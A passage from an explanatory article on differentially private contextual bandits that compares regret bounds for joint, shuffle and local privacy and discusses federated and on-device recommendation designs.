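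| Joint: Chen and colleagues | d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε | 100,300 | 103,200 |
| Joint, few items: Chen and colleagues | √(dT) + d^(3/2)/ε | 3,200 | 3,500 |
| Shuffle: Sarmasarkar | d^(3/2)√(T/ε) | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| Local: Chen and Rakhlin | √(d³T)/ε | 31,600 | 316,200 |
| Lower limit for local | d√T/ε | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 hardly changes Chen and colleagues' joint guarantees, but it makes the local one ten times worse. A better local algorithm could not avoid this, because the lower limit also rises tenfold. The table also shows that, with ten features, Chen and colleagues' general guarantee is weaker than Shariff and Sheffet's older one, although privacy accounts for much less of the newer guarantee.

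### Federated and on-device versions

LinUCB is easy to divide among many devices because A and b are sums, so each device can send only its own contribution. Without added noise, this federated version makes exactly the same recommendations as ordinary LinUCB, so those recommendations reveal just as much.

The error in a click count depends on whether the server or each device adds the noise. Suppose 10,000 devices each report whether their user clicked on a headline. If a trusted server adds Laplace noise once to the total, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε. If every device adds noise of that size to its own report, the standard deviation of the total's error is about 141/ε, which is 100 times as large. Adding noise on the device does, however, protect each report from the server.

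The company can also publish a private model, which each device combines with the user's own details to choose a recommendation. Attias and colleagues point out that this "billboard" design provides joint differential privacy. Ruth's device can choose a recommendation without sending her details. But in their method the company still collects users' true contexts and responses to train the model, so Ruth has to trust the company if she contributes data.

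A bandit algorithm that runs entirely on Ruth's device and learns only from her clicks needs no noise to hide them from strangers, but it learns slowly. A site with a million readers can learn within minutes that a new headline is unpopular, while Ruth's device would have to show her the headline to learn whether she likes it.

None of these designs hides a user's tastes from an onlooker if her device uses her exact details to choose what appears on the screen. The noise in local differential privacy protects only what the device sends. To hide her tastes on the screen too, the device would have to choose more randomly, and Shariff and Sheffet's result would apply again.
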